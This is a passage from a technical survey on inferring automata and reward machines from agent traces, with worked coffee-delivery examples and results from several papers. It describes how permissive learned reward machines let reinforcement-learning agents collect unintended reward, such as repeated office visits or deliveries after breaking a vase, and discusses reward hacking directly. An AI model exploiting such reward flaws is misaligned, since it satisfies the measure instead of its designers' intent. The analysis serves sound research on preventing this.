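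Their k-tails results show how models with many more states perform. They tested each model on the fifth of the runs they had held back, and measured the average share of a run's steps that the model could follow. On the airline logs, going from k = 1 to k = 2 increased the number of states from 38 to 732 and reduced this share from 97% to 77%. On logs of agents using desktop computers, the number of states rose from 25 to 1,544 and the share fell from nearly 100% to 86%. On the web-browsing logs, a rise from 25 to 164 states did not reduce the share. This measure is more lenient than recall, because a model gets partial credit for a run that it rejects near the end.

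Cho and colleagues' own method lies between these extremes. It merges all states that the same event leads to, so each automaton has one state per event plus a start state, for a total of 7 to 43 states. These automata followed at least 99.7% of the steps in new runs. On the eight datasets of real runs with outcome labels, they rejected every random trace and at least 99.9% of real runs with their events shuffled.

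Smaller changes were harder to detect. When the researchers replaced one event in a real run, inserted one or swapped two neighbours, the automata rejected between 77% and 100% of the altered runs, depending on the dataset. When they deleted one event, the automata rejected between 61% and 98%. An automaton that records only the latest event can check whether one step may directly follow another, but not whether the agent fetched the coffee ten steps earlier.

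## Do reward machines, which output a reward at every step, behave differently?

A reward machine with one state has no memory, so each reward depends only on the current event. The smallest machine that fits a single successful delivery, *co*, with rewards 0 and 1, has one state. It outputs 0 for every *c* and 1 for every *o*, so the agent gets a reward whenever it enters the office, with or without coffee.

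The smallest DFA for the same run is worse because it accepts every trace. It has only one label to match, while the reward machine must also match the reward of 0 for fetching the coffee, so the reward machine gives no reward for coffee that never reaches the office. A reward machine that rewards every step would fit only if every recorded step had earned a reward, which is rare in tasks with a goal.

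The learner needs a second state only when the same event has earned different rewards. If the agent also went to the office without coffee and earned 0, then *o* has earned both 0 and 1, and the machine needs memory to output the right one.

### A label for every beginning of a run

The reward at each step labels the trace up to that step, so the learner gets labels for a prefix-closed set of traces, meaning a set that contains every beginning of each of its traces. The run *co* therefore also gives *c* the label 0. With one label per run, *c* had to be included as a separate failure, and without it the learner dropped the office requirement.

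These labels mean something slightly different from a DFA's. The DFA for the coffee task accepts *coo* because the agent has delivered the coffee by then. The intended reward machine outputs 0 for the last step of *coo* because it gave the reward one step earlier.

Parac and colleagues add the missing labels themselves. Their learner receives whole runs that reached the goal or a dead end, and they add the beginnings of these runs as examples of unfinished runs. They say this helps prevent overgeneralisation.

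The extra labels prevent merges. Wu, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, call two states locally compatible if their outputs match on every input for which both have a recorded output. Two states can be merged only if they are compatible and every other pair that the merge would force together is compatible too. In the coffee task, *start* and *carrying* are incompatible because *o* earns 0 from one and 1 from the other. A state with no recorded outputs is compatible with every other state.

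The result also depends on where the outputs are. In a Moore machine they are on the states instead of the arrows, so the state after *co* must output 1 and can't also be a state that outputs 0. *Learning Moore Machines from Input-Output Traces* includes an output for the start state in every trace. If that output is 0, the runs *co* and *o* give the same labels as the earlier record with one success and three failures, so the smallest machines have three states, and there are 54 of them. Dumitru and colleagues leave out the start state's output, so the start state can also be the state after *co*, and two states are enough.

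Labelling every step doesn't make the smallest machine easy to find. The hardness result of Dumitru and colleagues for the prefixes of one string also holds for Mealy machines, even with only two events and two outputs. They build on a proof by Zhang (2020), which turns graph colouring, where joined vertices must have different colours, into a learning problem. Each vertex and edge of the graph becomes an event. If an edge joins vertices 1 and 2, the run "vertex 1, edge" succeeds and "vertex 2, edge" fails, so the two vertices must lead to different states. Vertices with no edge between them can share a state. The graph can be coloured with K colours exactly when K + 1 states are enough.

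When the record has several runs, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a machine whose size is at most some fixed power of the smallest size, unless P = NP. Fast learners may therefore return machines that are larger than necessary, and the fewest-states rule does not always cause their errors.

### Sixteen machines that pay more than once

Suppose the only possible rewards are 0 and 1, and the record holds *co* with rewards 0 then 1, and *o* with reward 0. The counts in this and the following parts are hand calculations, not published results.

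The smallest Mealy machines have two states, *start* and *carrying*. A *c* from *start* must lead to *carrying* and output 0. An *o* must output 0 from *start* and 1 from *carrying*. The rest is free:

- An *o* from *start* can loop or lead to *carrying*.
- An *o* from *carrying* can loop or lead back to *start*.
- A *c* from *carrying* can lead to either state and output either reward.

This gives 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 machines, no two of which output the same rewards on every trace.

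All 16 machines can give a reward more than once. They have only two states, so after the delivery each must be in *start* or *carrying*. From *carrying*, another *o* earns a second reward immediately. From *start*, the agent can earn one by fetching more coffee and taking it to the office. The intended machine has a third state, *done*, from which it never gives another reward. The record contains no events after the delivery, so *done* can be merged with one of the other two states without contradicting the record.

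Only two of the 16 machines output their first reward at the right time, on the first *o* after a *c*. One of them then rewards every later visit to the office, even without new coffee. The other gives one reward for each fresh delivery, which might be what the designer wanted if the job is to keep the office supplied.

To compare the machines by their first positive reward, we count a trace as accepted if the machine outputs a positive reward at any step. Of the 14 machines that get the first positive reward wrong, ten are strictly more permissive than the coffee task, two are strictly more restrictive and two are incomparable with it. Of the 54 smallest DFAs for nearly the same labels, only three were strictly more permissive and 17 were strictly more restrictive.

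The difference comes from the reward on *c* from *carrying*, which the recorded runs don't determine. Half of the 16 machines give a reward for fetching a second coffee, because the agent never fetched one in those runs. If every arrow that no run used must output 0, eight machines remain. Two of these get the first reward right, two are more permissive, two are more restrictive and two are incomparable, so neither kind of error is more common. All eight can still give a reward more than once, because the second reward comes from an arrow that must output 1 to match the recorded runs.

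Restricting the kind of machine can prevent repeated rewards. Xu and colleagues describe a subclass of reward machines for tasks with sparse rewards. Some states are marked as final, and the machine outputs 1 when it enters a final state from another state, and 0 otherwise. A final state can loop to itself but can't be part of any longer cycle, so the machine can't return to a final state after leaving it. For the two-run record, this restriction raises the minimum number of states to three.

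| Machines allowed | Fewest states | Machines that fit | First payment right | More permissive | More restrictive | Incomparable | Can pay twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any rewards of 0 or 1 | 2 | 16 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Unused arrows output 0 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Final states as in Xu and colleagues | 3 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, only the intended machine gives the first reward correctly. Parac and colleagues' encoding also rules out a second reward, because it has a single accepting state with no arrows out of it. In both cases, the designer specifies that the task ends, which the record didn't show.

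Runs that continue after the delivery can supply the same information. Two such runs are *coo* with rewards 0, 1, 0 and *coco* with rewards 0, 1, 0, 0. A two-state machine can still fit either run alone, but fitting both requires a third state. Of the 108 smallest machines that then fit, 12 never output a reward of 1 a second time. The other 96 have the extra state but still output a reward of 1 more than once on some unrecorded run.

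Some learners can't use *coo* because they delete immediate repeats, which turns it into *co*. The learner in *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) deletes repeats but compensates by requiring any event that leads into a state to loop there as well. Under this constraint, *coco* is enough to require a third state.

If every episode ends as soon as the agent delivers the coffee, the record can't contain either of these runs. The error does no harm during training, because the episode ends before the agent can earn a second reward. It matters if someone later uses the machine in an office where the agent keeps working after a delivery, since the agent could collect rewards by walking in and out of the office.

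### Default rewards for unrecorded steps

A learner also needs a rule for steps that no run contains, and the choice of rule can make the same merged machine permissive or restrictive. Xu and colleagues' faster method adapts RPNI to reward machines, so it merges states unless doing so would change a recorded reward. On the two-run record, it can't merge *carrying* with *start*, but the states after *o* and *co* have no recorded outputs, so it merges both into *start*. The only missing arrow is then the one for *c* from *carrying*.

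Xu and colleagues send missing transitions to a sink state whose output is "fixed but arbitrary". *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* instead treats the transitions missing from its diagrams as loops that output 0. The table shows how each choice affects an agent that fetches coffee twice before going to the office.

| After a second *c* | What the agent earns |
|---|---|
| A sink that outputs 0 | Nothing for this delivery or any later one |
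| A sink that outputs 1 | A reward for every later event, whatever it does |
| A loop that outputs 0 | The correct reward for this delivery |

With the loop, the result is the machine that gives one reward for each fresh delivery. The loop works well here because a second coffee doesn't change anything.

In a Moore machine, a loop repeats the state's output. The simplest algorithm in *Learning Moore Machines from Input-Output Traces* builds the tree and adds loops for the missing events, without merging any states. The state after *co* outputs 1, so its loops output 1 for every later event. That is correct if the output means "the task is done", but if it is a reward, the agent receives 1 on every step for the rest of the run.

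Wu and colleagues fill in some outputs using those from other states. If an input always has the same output, they remove it before learning and give it that output in every state of the finished machine. In the two-run record, *c* has only produced a reward of 0, so it would produce 0 in every state, leaving eight of the 16 machines. This is a sensible guess when rewards are sparse, but it can be too restrictive if *c* should produce a reward in a state the agent has not yet reached. Toro Icarte and colleagues use the average recorded reward for each pair of state and event. For a pair that never occurred, their formula gives 0.

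### A broken vase

In a third event, *d*, the agent breaks a vase. The designer wants no delivery after that to earn anything. Breaking the vase itself earns 0, like most other steps.

If the episode ends when the vase breaks, the machine needs no state to record the break. It only has to output 0 for *d*, because there are no later steps to reward. In the mining task in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, for example, stepping into a trap ends the episode with no reward. As with repeated rewards, a machine without the prohibition is correct only in environments that end the episode at the break.

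If the episode continues, the machine must treat an office visit differently after a broken vase. With only the runs *co* and *o* in the record, 256 two-state machines fit, and none of them enforces the rule. Both states can still lead to a reward, so the agent can break a vase, carry on and be rewarded.

Suppose the record also contains *dco* with rewards 0, 0, 0, a run in which the agent breaks a vase and then delivers the coffee. Two states are still enough. The state after *d* can't be *start*, because *co* from there earns a reward, so *d* must lead to *carrying*. The next *c* must then lead back to *start*, so that the final *o* earns 0. With this one violation in the record, sixteen two-state machines fit, and all of them reward the agent for *do*, which means breaking a vase and going straight to the office.

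Adding the run *do* with rewards 0, 0 rules out all 16 machines. The state after *d* now differs from *carrying*, because *o* earns 0 after *d* and 1 from *carrying*. The run *dco* already separated it from *start*. The smallest machines that fit therefore have three states, and there are 11,664 of them. Only 54 of these, or one in 216, never give a reward after a broken vase. In the others, some further event undoes the violation or earns a reward. For example, the agent might break a vase, visit the office, and then make a delivery that earns the full reward.

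The intended machine is among the 54, although a DFA for the same task needs four states. The DFA needs separate states for success and violation because it accepts in one and rejects in the other. The reward machine outputs 0 forever after either a delivery or a broken vase, so one state can serve for both. Once the record requires a separate state for *done*, the prohibition adds no more states, so the fewest-states rule no longer favours dropping it, nor does it favour keeping it.

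Xu and colleagues' driving task has a prohibition of this kind. A car must drive from A to B, stopping for exactly one time unit at each intersection on ordinary roads and not stopping on priority roads. After a period such as 100 time units, it receives a reward of 1 if it has reached B and obeyed the rules, and 0 otherwise. Stopping in the wrong place doesn't change the reward immediately. The violation affects the recorded rewards only if the car goes on to reach B, because a car that doesn't reach B receives 0 whether or not it broke a rule.

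Immediate penalties are easier to learn. Parac and colleagues assume a reward of −1 for runs that end in a dead end, 1 for runs that reach the goal and 0 for unfinished runs. If breaking a vase immediately earned −1, a single recorded *d* would determine that penalty in *start*. But the penalty for breaking a vase while carrying coffee would remain undetermined until a run such as *cd* showed it or the learner filled it in by default.

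### When no recorded step earns a reward

If every recorded reward is 0, the smallest machine has one state and outputs 0 for every recorded event. This machine is as restrictive as possible, like a DFA learned only from failures.

An agent exploring a hard task can spend a long time in this situation. Its runs may break every constraint in the task, but the learner infers none of the constraints, because the machine that never gives a reward already fits every run. The learner can begin to infer constraints only once some run has earned a reward, since it can then compare similar runs with different rewards.

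An agent's behaviour can separate states even without rewards. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, assume that the learner knows how an optimal agent acts after each possible history up to some length. If the agent acts differently in the same place after two histories, those histories must lead to different states of the reward machine. In the coffee task, an agent standing between the coffee machine and the office heads for the office if it has coffee and for the coffee machine if it doesn't. Its behaviour therefore separates *start* from *carrying* without any failed runs.

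Shehab and colleagues still look for the machine with the fewest states, but only among machines that lead to the same behaviour. To include the rule about vases, the learner would need to know how the agent behaves after breaking one, and a careful agent's log doesn't contain this information. The histories their theorem requires can also be long. They prove that a length of the number of places times the square of the maximum number of machine states is always enough. For an office with 108 squares and a machine with up to four states, this is 1,728 steps.

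### Correct rewards with too little memory

A reward machine can output every reward correctly and still be of little use to the agent. Toro Icarte and colleagues show this with a task in which a hallway connects three rooms and the agent sees only the room it is in. Pressing a button in the orange room makes a cookie appear at random in the blue or the green room. The agent gets a reward of 1 for eating the cookie and can then press the button again.

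Eating a cookie is one of the input events, so a machine with one state can output 1 for that event and 0 for all others, which is always correct. But this machine doesn't record whether the agent has pressed the button or already found the blue room empty. An agent with no other memory wouldn't know where to go from the hallway.

This problem comes from choosing the smallest machine, but it isn't a permissive error, because the machine never rewards anything it shouldn't. Toro Icarte and colleagues want the machine to serve as the agent's memory as well as to output rewards, and matching the rewards doesn't guarantee that it will work as memory.

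They consider two other criteria. The first is to choose the machine whose best policy earns the most reward. Three states are enough for this in the cookie task, but comparing machines would require finding the best policy for each, which they think would take too much computation. The second is to choose a machine that helps predict what the agent will observe next. Their machine for this has four states: no cookie, a cookie in an unknown room, a cookie in the green room, and a cookie in the blue room.

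To score a machine on the second criterion, the learner takes the machine state and observation at each recorded step and counts the different observations that ever came next in the record. It adds up the logarithms of these counts and looks for the machine with the lowest total. If the machine has only one state, an agent in the hallway may next see any of five things: the orange room, or either of the other two rooms with or without a cookie. If the machine's state shows that the cookie is in the green room, only three remain, so the step adds log 3 to the total instead of log 5.

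This method limits the number of states but doesn't minimise it. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that, with unlimited exploration, any machine within the limit that makes the environment fully predictable achieves the lowest score. With a short record, extra states can lower the score just by dividing the data into smaller groups, each with fewer next observations.

The prediction criterion may not preserve a task's constraints. In the coffee task, carrying a cup doesn't change which squares the agent can reach next, so separating *start* from *carrying* wouldn't improve the score. Separating them would help if the reward were part of the observation, which Toro Icarte and colleagues note is always possible. Even then, a rule about vases would affect the score only if the record contained runs that broke the rule.

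Wu and colleagues' example is closer to a permissive error. The agent must collect a key, use it to enter a locked room with a toilet, and then sit on a sofa in another room to earn a reward. The smallest reward machine ignores the key and has only two states, before and after the agent reaches the toilet. It would therefore reward a run in which the agent reached the toilet without a key and then sat on the sofa. No such run is possible in this building, so no recorded reward can contradict the machine. In a building where the door was unlocked, the agent could skip the key and still be rewarded.

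Wu and colleagues focus on the agent's memory, since an agent that doesn't know whether it has the key can't tell whether the door will open. They learn a second automaton, called a transition machine, that predicts the next observation, and the agent uses the states of both. They represent both as dual-behaviour Mealy machines, which separate two kinds of input. Events such as finding the key change the state but produce only a placeholder output, while pairs of an observation and an action produce real outputs but leave the state unchanged. Because placeholder outputs are all the same, only differences in the real outputs can prevent a merge.

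Their guarantee of finding the smallest correct machine requires a record that covers every state and transition. For any two recorded beginnings that lead to different states, the record must also show different outputs for the same input. This is a characteristic sample in another form, and having an output at every step doesn't remove the need for it. (Wu and colleagues point out that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the record only has to prevent incorrect merges.)

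One of their experiments shows that conflicting outputs can also produce too many states. On a 25 × 25 grid, some squares are passable only at certain times, so the same move from the same square may earn different rewards. When they learned the reward machine without using the transition machine, it had 218 states with 1,000 recorded runs and 15 with 10,000. When they added the transition machine's state to each observation, it had two states in both cases.

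### Which permissive errors remain

With a reward recorded at every step, the learner can rule out a wrong machine if it would output a positive reward at any recorded step where the actual reward was zero. A longer run therefore provides more checks, but only on the steps it contains. The table compares the runs needed to expose each error with one label per run and with a reward at every step.

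| Permissive error | One label per run | A reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Pays for coffee that never reaches the office | A separate failure, *c* | The success *co* |
| Pays for an office visit without coffee | The failure *o* | The failure *o* |
| Pays again after the delivery | Doesn't arise, since each run has one label | Runs that continue after the delivery |
| Pays for a delivery after a broken vase | Runs that break a vase and deliver anyway | Runs that break a vase and deliver anyway |

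Only the first error disappears without an extra run. The other two still need the same kind of evidence to rule them out, and giving the reward repeatedly is a new error. To learn the vase rule, the learner needs a run in which the agent breaks the rule, finishes the job and receives no reward. A careful demonstrator never produces such a run.

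## Does an agent's own experience correct a machine that is too permissive?

An agent that learns by trial and error makes mistakes a careful demonstrator would avoid, so it may produce a run that its machine gets wrong. If it also receives the true reward for that run, the learner can compare that reward with the machine's output and correct the machine. This repairs many permissive errors, and it tends to find them sooner than restrictive ones. But an error can last indefinitely if the agent has no reason to try a run that would expose it.

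### Relearning after a contradiction

Xu and colleagues' method alternates between learning the machine and learning how to act. It keeps a current machine, a sample of past episodes, and a table of action values for each of the machine's states.

1. The agent runs an episode. The table for the machine's current state determines most of its actions, and it chooses the rest at random.
2. The learner feeds the episode's events to the machine and compares the outputs with the rewards that the agent received.
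3. If they agree, the agent continues with the same machine. If they differ at any step, the episode is a counterexample, and the learner adds it to the sample.
4. The learner finds a smallest machine that fits the whole sample, and the agent starts again with new tables.

The learner eventually stops replacing its machine, for the same reason that the fewest-states rule eventually succeeds on labelled traces. Only finitely many machines are no larger than the true one, and the learner never returns to one that a counterexample has ruled out.

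Xu and colleagues prove that the last machine almost surely gives the right reward for every sequence of events that can occur in the environment. The proof assumes that the agent keeps choosing some actions at random, so that it eventually tries every possible sequence, and that episodes are very long. For an office with 108 squares and a three-state machine, the formula in the proof requires about 2.6 × 10³³ steps per episode. In their office experiments, the agent reached an optimal policy with episodes of 1,000 steps, but those experiments used the faster merging method, which has no such guarantee.

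### An error that the agent finds and one that it avoids

Suppose the record again contains *co* with rewards 0 and 1, and *o* with reward 0, so that 16 two-state machines fit it. The learner might pick one in which an *o* from *start* leads to *carrying*. This machine rewards a second visit to the office even if the agent never fetched any coffee.

The agent soon tries this because of how the method updates its tables. After each step, the method updates the table for the machine's current state with the true reward, and the table for every other state with the reward the machine would have output there. So when the agent enters the office from *start* and earns nothing, the table for *carrying* is updated with a reward of 1. This raises the value of a first office visit in the table for *start*, because that visit leads to *carrying*. The agent walks into the office, steps out and walks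 in again. The machine outputs 1, but the true reward is 0. Adding *oo* with rewards of 0 and 0 to the sample rules out eight of the 16 machines, including every one with this error.

Suppose the learner picks a machine with a restrictive error, in which a second *c* earns 0 and leads from *carrying* back to *start*. This machine gives a reward of 0 for *cco*, which should earn 1. A trained agent fetches one coffee and goes straight to the office, so it doesn't encounter the error. A random move back to the coffee machine may not reveal the error either, because the reward machine then returns to *start*, and the agent follows the table for *start* and fetches a third coffee. When it delivers that coffee, the trace is *ccco*, for which the reward machine gives the correct rewards.

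To expose the error, the agent has to take two coffees to the office even though the values in its table favour going back to the coffee machine. Suppose the office is three steps away and the agent picks one of four moves at random on a tenth of its steps, which is the exploration rate in *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2020). All three steps must be random moves in the right direction, which has a probability of 0.025³, or 1 in 64,000. The odds are better early in training, because the agent's choices are still close to random.

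The automaton has even more influence when it supplies all the training rewards. In one method that Furelos-Blanco and colleagues test, the agent learns from a reward of 1 whenever the automaton enters its accepting state, regardless of the environment's reward. The method uses the true outcome only to check the automaton.

### Constraints that are worth breaking

The agent won't test every order of events that the machine wrongly rewards. It looks for the quickest reward, so once trained it will break a constraint missing from the machine only if that saves time.

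In the driving task of Xu and colleagues, a car must stop at intersections on ordinary roads and must not stop on priority roads. If the machine lacks the first rule, the car saves time by driving straight through, reaches B and earns nothing, which gives the learner a counterexample. If the machine lacks the second rule, a trained car still obeys that rule, because stopping would only delay the car. The learner then depends on random moves to find the error.

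The same is true of the vase. If it stands on the shortest route to the office, the agent will break it, deliver the coffee and find that the delivery earned no reward. If the vase is in a corner, the machine can lack the rule against breaking it for a very long time, which does no harm until someone moves the vase into the agent's way.

In the driving experiment, the agent reached an optimal policy within 100,000 training steps. In a typical run, its final machine differed from the true machine but gave the same rewards for every sequence of events possible on that map.

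### Goal, dead-end and incomplete traces

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues run a similar loop with a subgoal automaton. It has one accepting state for success and one rejecting state for failures that the agent can't undo, and no arrows lead out of either. At every step, the agent observes whether the episode has ended and whether it has reached the goal, so the learner can label every trace as goal, dead-end or incomplete. The automaton must end in the accepting state on a goal trace, in the rejecting state on a dead-end trace (such as one that ends on a decoration), and in neither on an incomplete trace.

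Any mismatch stops the episode and makes the learner look for a new smallest automaton. Because the check runs at every step, it catches a wrong acceptance at the event that caused it. For example, if the record contains only the goal trace *co*, a smallest automaton may accept as soon as the agent has coffee. The next time the agent picks up a coffee, the automaton accepts but the episode isn't over. The learner then records *c* as an incomplete trace, which it needed to keep the office requirement.

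The check also catches a false rejection immediately, because the automaton enters its rejecting state before the episode ends. A missed success takes longer to find, since the agent must first complete the whole task in a way the automaton doesn't recognise.

The table shows the average number of traces of each type in the record when the learner found its final automaton. The first three tasks are in the office, the next two in a crafting game, and the last in a box of moving coloured balls.

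| Task | Goal | Dead-end | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver coffee | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Deliver coffee and mail | 3.9 | 9.3 | 15.8 |
| Visit four places in order | 1.6 | 15.2 | 38.1 |
| Make a plank (two subgoals) | 1.4 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Get a gem (five subgoals) | 1.2 | 0 | 115.6 |
| Touch red, green, then blue | 7.0 | 0 | 20.0 |

The last three tasks have no dead ends, so their automata have no rejecting state, and each incomplete trace in those rows must come from a run that an earlier automaton accepted too soon. Across the ten crafting tasks, the averages add up to about 258 incomplete traces and 22 goal traces. Ten of the 22 are the first success in each task, which the learner waits for before it builds any automaton. That leaves about 12 missed successes, so the learner corrected about 20 times as many wrong acceptances as missed successes.

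This ratio fits the claim that agents discover permissive errors first, but it could also arise because unfinished runs are much more common than successes, which gives a wrong acceptance more chances to show up. The counts also leave out restrictive errors that no agent found. Any such errors did little harm in these environments, since agents with learned automata did about as well as agents with handwritten ones, except on tasks where the learner often ran out of time, such as the gem task (nine of 20 runs).

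### When nothing contradicts the machine

Relearning the machine requires new episodes with true rewards. If the learner has only a fixed log or a set of demonstrations, an agent can still train on the resulting machine and settle on an order of steps that the machine wrongly rewards. Without new true rewards, the error isn't corrected.

An episode that ends at a violation can also hide an error if the learner doesn't record why the episode ended. Suppose the agent steps on a decoration before delivering anything, and the episode ends there. A machine that ignores decorations correctly outputs a reward of 0, so Xu and colleagues' method, which compares rewards, finds no contradiction. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' learner records the same run as a dead-end trace, which its automaton must reject.

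Having many dead-end traces can cause a different problem. Parac and colleagues found that their learner at first captured only the rule about avoiding decorations, because an agent moving at random hits decorations more often than it delivers coffee. Giving rarer types of trace more weight made learning faster and more stable.

Sometimes the training reward leaves out a constraint. If the reward program rewards deliveries made after a vase is broken, then a machine that also rewards them is correct as far as the learner can tell. More experience only adds runs on which the machine and the program agree. The proof by Xu and colleagues guarantees a match with the reward function, which may not include everything the designer wanted.

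The building may also enforce a constraint, as the locked door did in Wu and colleagues' example. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues show a grid in which the agent can't reach the office without first passing the coffee machine. The smallest automaton for that grid has a single arrow, for the office, so it omits the coffee step. To avoid this, they train on 50 randomly generated grids. Parac and colleagues describe the same problem and note that unreliable detectors may accidentally help. For instance, if a detector falsely reports the office before the agent has reached the coffee, the learner gets an unfinished run that starts with *o*.

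These hidden errors matter when someone reuses the machine, which is one reason for learning it. *FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) describes reward machines designed for transfer between environments. An arrow can refer to "any blue checkpoint" instead of naming particular checkpoints, so the machine can still apply when their number changes. Relearning can continue in the new environment if it supplies true rewards, but if the machine replaces those rewards, nothing corrects its errors. In a building with a separate route to the office, an agent could then skip the coffee and still earn its reward. If episodes no longer end at the delivery, it might earn the reward repeatedly.

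### Why a small gap can matter so much

*Reward hacking* means finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides it into two overlapping categories, flawed rewards and environments that have bugs or lack constraints. Exploiting a permissive machine belongs mainly to the first category. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) calls this reward gaming and describes it as solvable in principle by improving the model of the reward. Relearning the machine from counterexamples is one way to do that, provided the agent's runs reveal the flaw.

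Precision can badly understate the danger of a permissive automaton. The automaton that accepts any trace with at least one *c* has a precision of 97% on traces of up to ten events. Suppose an agent trains on it and is rewarded as soon as the automaton accepts. Agents in reinforcement learning usually value early rewards more than late ones, so this agent learns to fetch a coffee and stop. Every run of the trained agent then produces the trace *c*, which is one of the few that the automaton wrongly accepts.

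Low recall can be much less serious. The automaton that accepts only *co* rejects nearly every correct trace, yet an agent trained on it delivers the coffee. The agent needs only one correct order that pays. (It would be in trouble if it couldn't produce that one, for example because every run began in the office.)

The difference arises because training searches for the runs with the highest reward, however rare they are among all possible runs. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) makes a similar point about learned rewards in general, which may be vulnerable if they are pathologically high along even one dimension.

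How often this happens with learned reward machines is unclear. Xu and colleagues, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, and Parac and colleagues don't measure how much reward an agent collects by exploiting its machine's errors, and a published measurement is hard to find. The counts of wrong acceptances in the crafting tasks come close, but they don't distinguish agents that were pursuing the wrong reward from agents that came across it while exploring.

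### Gathering failures on purpose

A learner can request the runs it needs instead of waiting for the agent to produce them. One of Gaon and Brafman's methods uses L\*, an algorithm that queries whether particular traces succeed. The agent tries to carry out each trace and reports the result. In the coffee task, L\* could query *o* or *c* even if the agent had no reason to try them.

If the agent fails to produce a trace within a fixed number of attempts, Gaon and Brafman's program labels the trace a failure. A valid trace that is hard to carry out can therefore be mislabelled, and the learner may then build an automaton that is too restrictive and rejects good runs. Their proof that the agent reaches an optimal policy avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can try for as long as it takes and never entirely stops choosing any action.

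When event detectors are unreliable, an apparent counterexample may be a detection error. Parac and colleagues therefore relearn the machine only when its average error per episode since the last relearning exceeds a threshold. An episode's error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the machine assigned to the correct outcome (goal, dead end or incomplete). If the machine assigns a probability of 99% to the goal when the task is still incomplete, the error is about 4.6. With their threshold of 0.6, and no error in the other episodes, such mistakes trigger relearning only when they occur in more than about 13% of episodes. An agent that keeps taking a wrongly rewarded shortcut will soon exceed this rate, but a restrictive error that the agent rarely encounters may never trigger relearning.

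Because their learner doesn't have to fit every trace, it may also ignore a rare but valid one if that gives a simpler machine. Training makes this more likely. Parac and colleagues warn that an agent following its current machine may collect goal traces along only one path and miss the dead-end and incomplete traces that the learner needs. The collected traces may then include fewer and fewer of the failures that keep the machine from becoming too permissive.

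To fix this, they generate extra traces from the existing machine. The program lists every path from the start to the accepting or rejecting state, takes all the subsequences of each path, and labels each one with the machine's output. If the machine requires coffee and then the office, this gives *co* as a goal trace and both *c* and *o* as incomplete traces. These incomplete traces are the failures that separate the machine's states, so the learner keeps them even if the agent no longer produces them. On a task with four coloured balls and noisy detectors, adding such traces made the agent learn substantially faster.

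However, the generated traces also reproduce the machine's errors. If the machine has dropped the coffee requirement and rewards any office visit, its only successful path is *o*, so the program generates *o* as a goal trace. Parac and colleagues give generated traces a quarter of the weight of observed ones, so enough real failures can outweigh them. Until the agent observes those failures, the generated traces support the permissive machine.

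## What can be added to a size rule so that unbroken constraints survive?

Traces generated from a machine can protect only the constraints that the machine already enforces. To keep a constraint that no recorded run broke, a learner needs some other reason to reject unseen traces. The fewest-states rule favours merging states, and a record of successes gives the learner no reason to keep them apart. If this is why constraints disappear, a learner with a reason to reject unseen traces should be able to keep those constraints even without examples of failure. Three published methods each supply such a reason.

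### The smallest language under a state limit

Avellaneda and Petrenko (2019), in *Inferring DFA without Negative Examples*, limit the number of states to n instead of minimising it. They look for a language-minimal DFA among those that have at most n states and accept every recorded success, meaning one whose language doesn't strictly contain the language of any other candidate. The state limit alone would still allow the automaton that accepts everything. Choosing the smallest language without a state limit would give an automaton that accepts only the recorded successes. With both conditions, a learner that sees only successes can identify the task in the limit, which Gold's theorem rules out for DFAs of unrestricted size.

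If the intended automaton has at most n states, it is one of the candidates, because it accepts every recorded success. Any permissive version of the task strictly contains the intended language, so it isn't language-minimal and the learner can't return it, however few successes are recorded. Under the fewest-states rule, a permissive version with fewer states ranks ahead of the intended automaton unless a recorded failure contradicts it.

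The learner may still return an automaton that accepts some bad traces if it also rejects some good ones, because then neither the automaton's language nor the task's contains the other. The argument doesn't apply if the task needs more than n states.

A tight limit on size causes permissive errors even when the learner doesn't prefer fewer states within that limit. Suppose the only success is *co* and the limit is two states. Two of the trace's three beginnings (the empty trace, *c* and *co*) must then share a state. As the merges of the prefix tree showed, each way of sharing makes the automaton wrongly accept *o*, *c* or the empty trace. The intended automaton avoids all of these errors with three states.

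### Counting accepted traces

Bordais and Neider count the traces of up to 2n − 2 events that each candidate accepts, instead of comparing the candidates' languages. They prove that a candidate with the lowest count is always language-minimal.

The proof uses the known fact that two DFAs with n and m states and different languages disagree on some trace of at most n + m − 2 events. One way to show this is to sort the states of both automata into two groups, accepting and rejecting, and then repeatedly split any group in which the same event leads two states to different groups. Each round covers traces one event longer than the last, and the process stops when a round splits nothing. There are two groups at the start and at most n + m at the end, so at most n + m − 2 rounds split a group.

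Suppose candidate A has the lowest count, but the language of another candidate, B, lies strictly inside A's. Both have at most n states, so A accepts some trace of at most 2n − 2 events that B rejects. B accepts nothing that A rejects, so B's count is lower than A's, which is a contradiction.

The table applies this rule to the single success *co* and gives the errors on the 31 traces of up to four events. This section's counts for the coffee task are hand calculations, not published results.

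| Maximum states | What the selected automaton accepts | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything | 15 | 0 |
| 2 | *o*, *ooo* and eight of the 16 deliveries, up to length four | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | *co* repeated any number of times, including none | 1 | 14 |
| 4 or more | Only *co* | 0 | 15 |

In the two-state automaton, *c* loops at the start state, *o* leads from there to the accepting state, and either event then leads back to the start. Of the traces with up to two events, it accepts only *o* and *co*, so the coffee is still optional. It also rejects the good delivery *coo*. With three states, the learner could have avoided the permissive errors, but the automaton with the lowest count accepts the empty trace. With four, the learner memorises the record. No limit produces the coffee task, because one delivery doesn't contain enough information about the task.

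More successes can supply this information. Suppose the record contains all 16 deliveries of up to four events, and the limit is three states. Every candidate accepts those 16 traces, and the intended automaton accepts no others of up to four events. Any candidate with a different language differs from the intended automaton on at least one trace in that range, so it must accept at least one extra trace. The counting rule therefore returns the coffee task, with both the coffee and office requirements, even though the record contains no failures.

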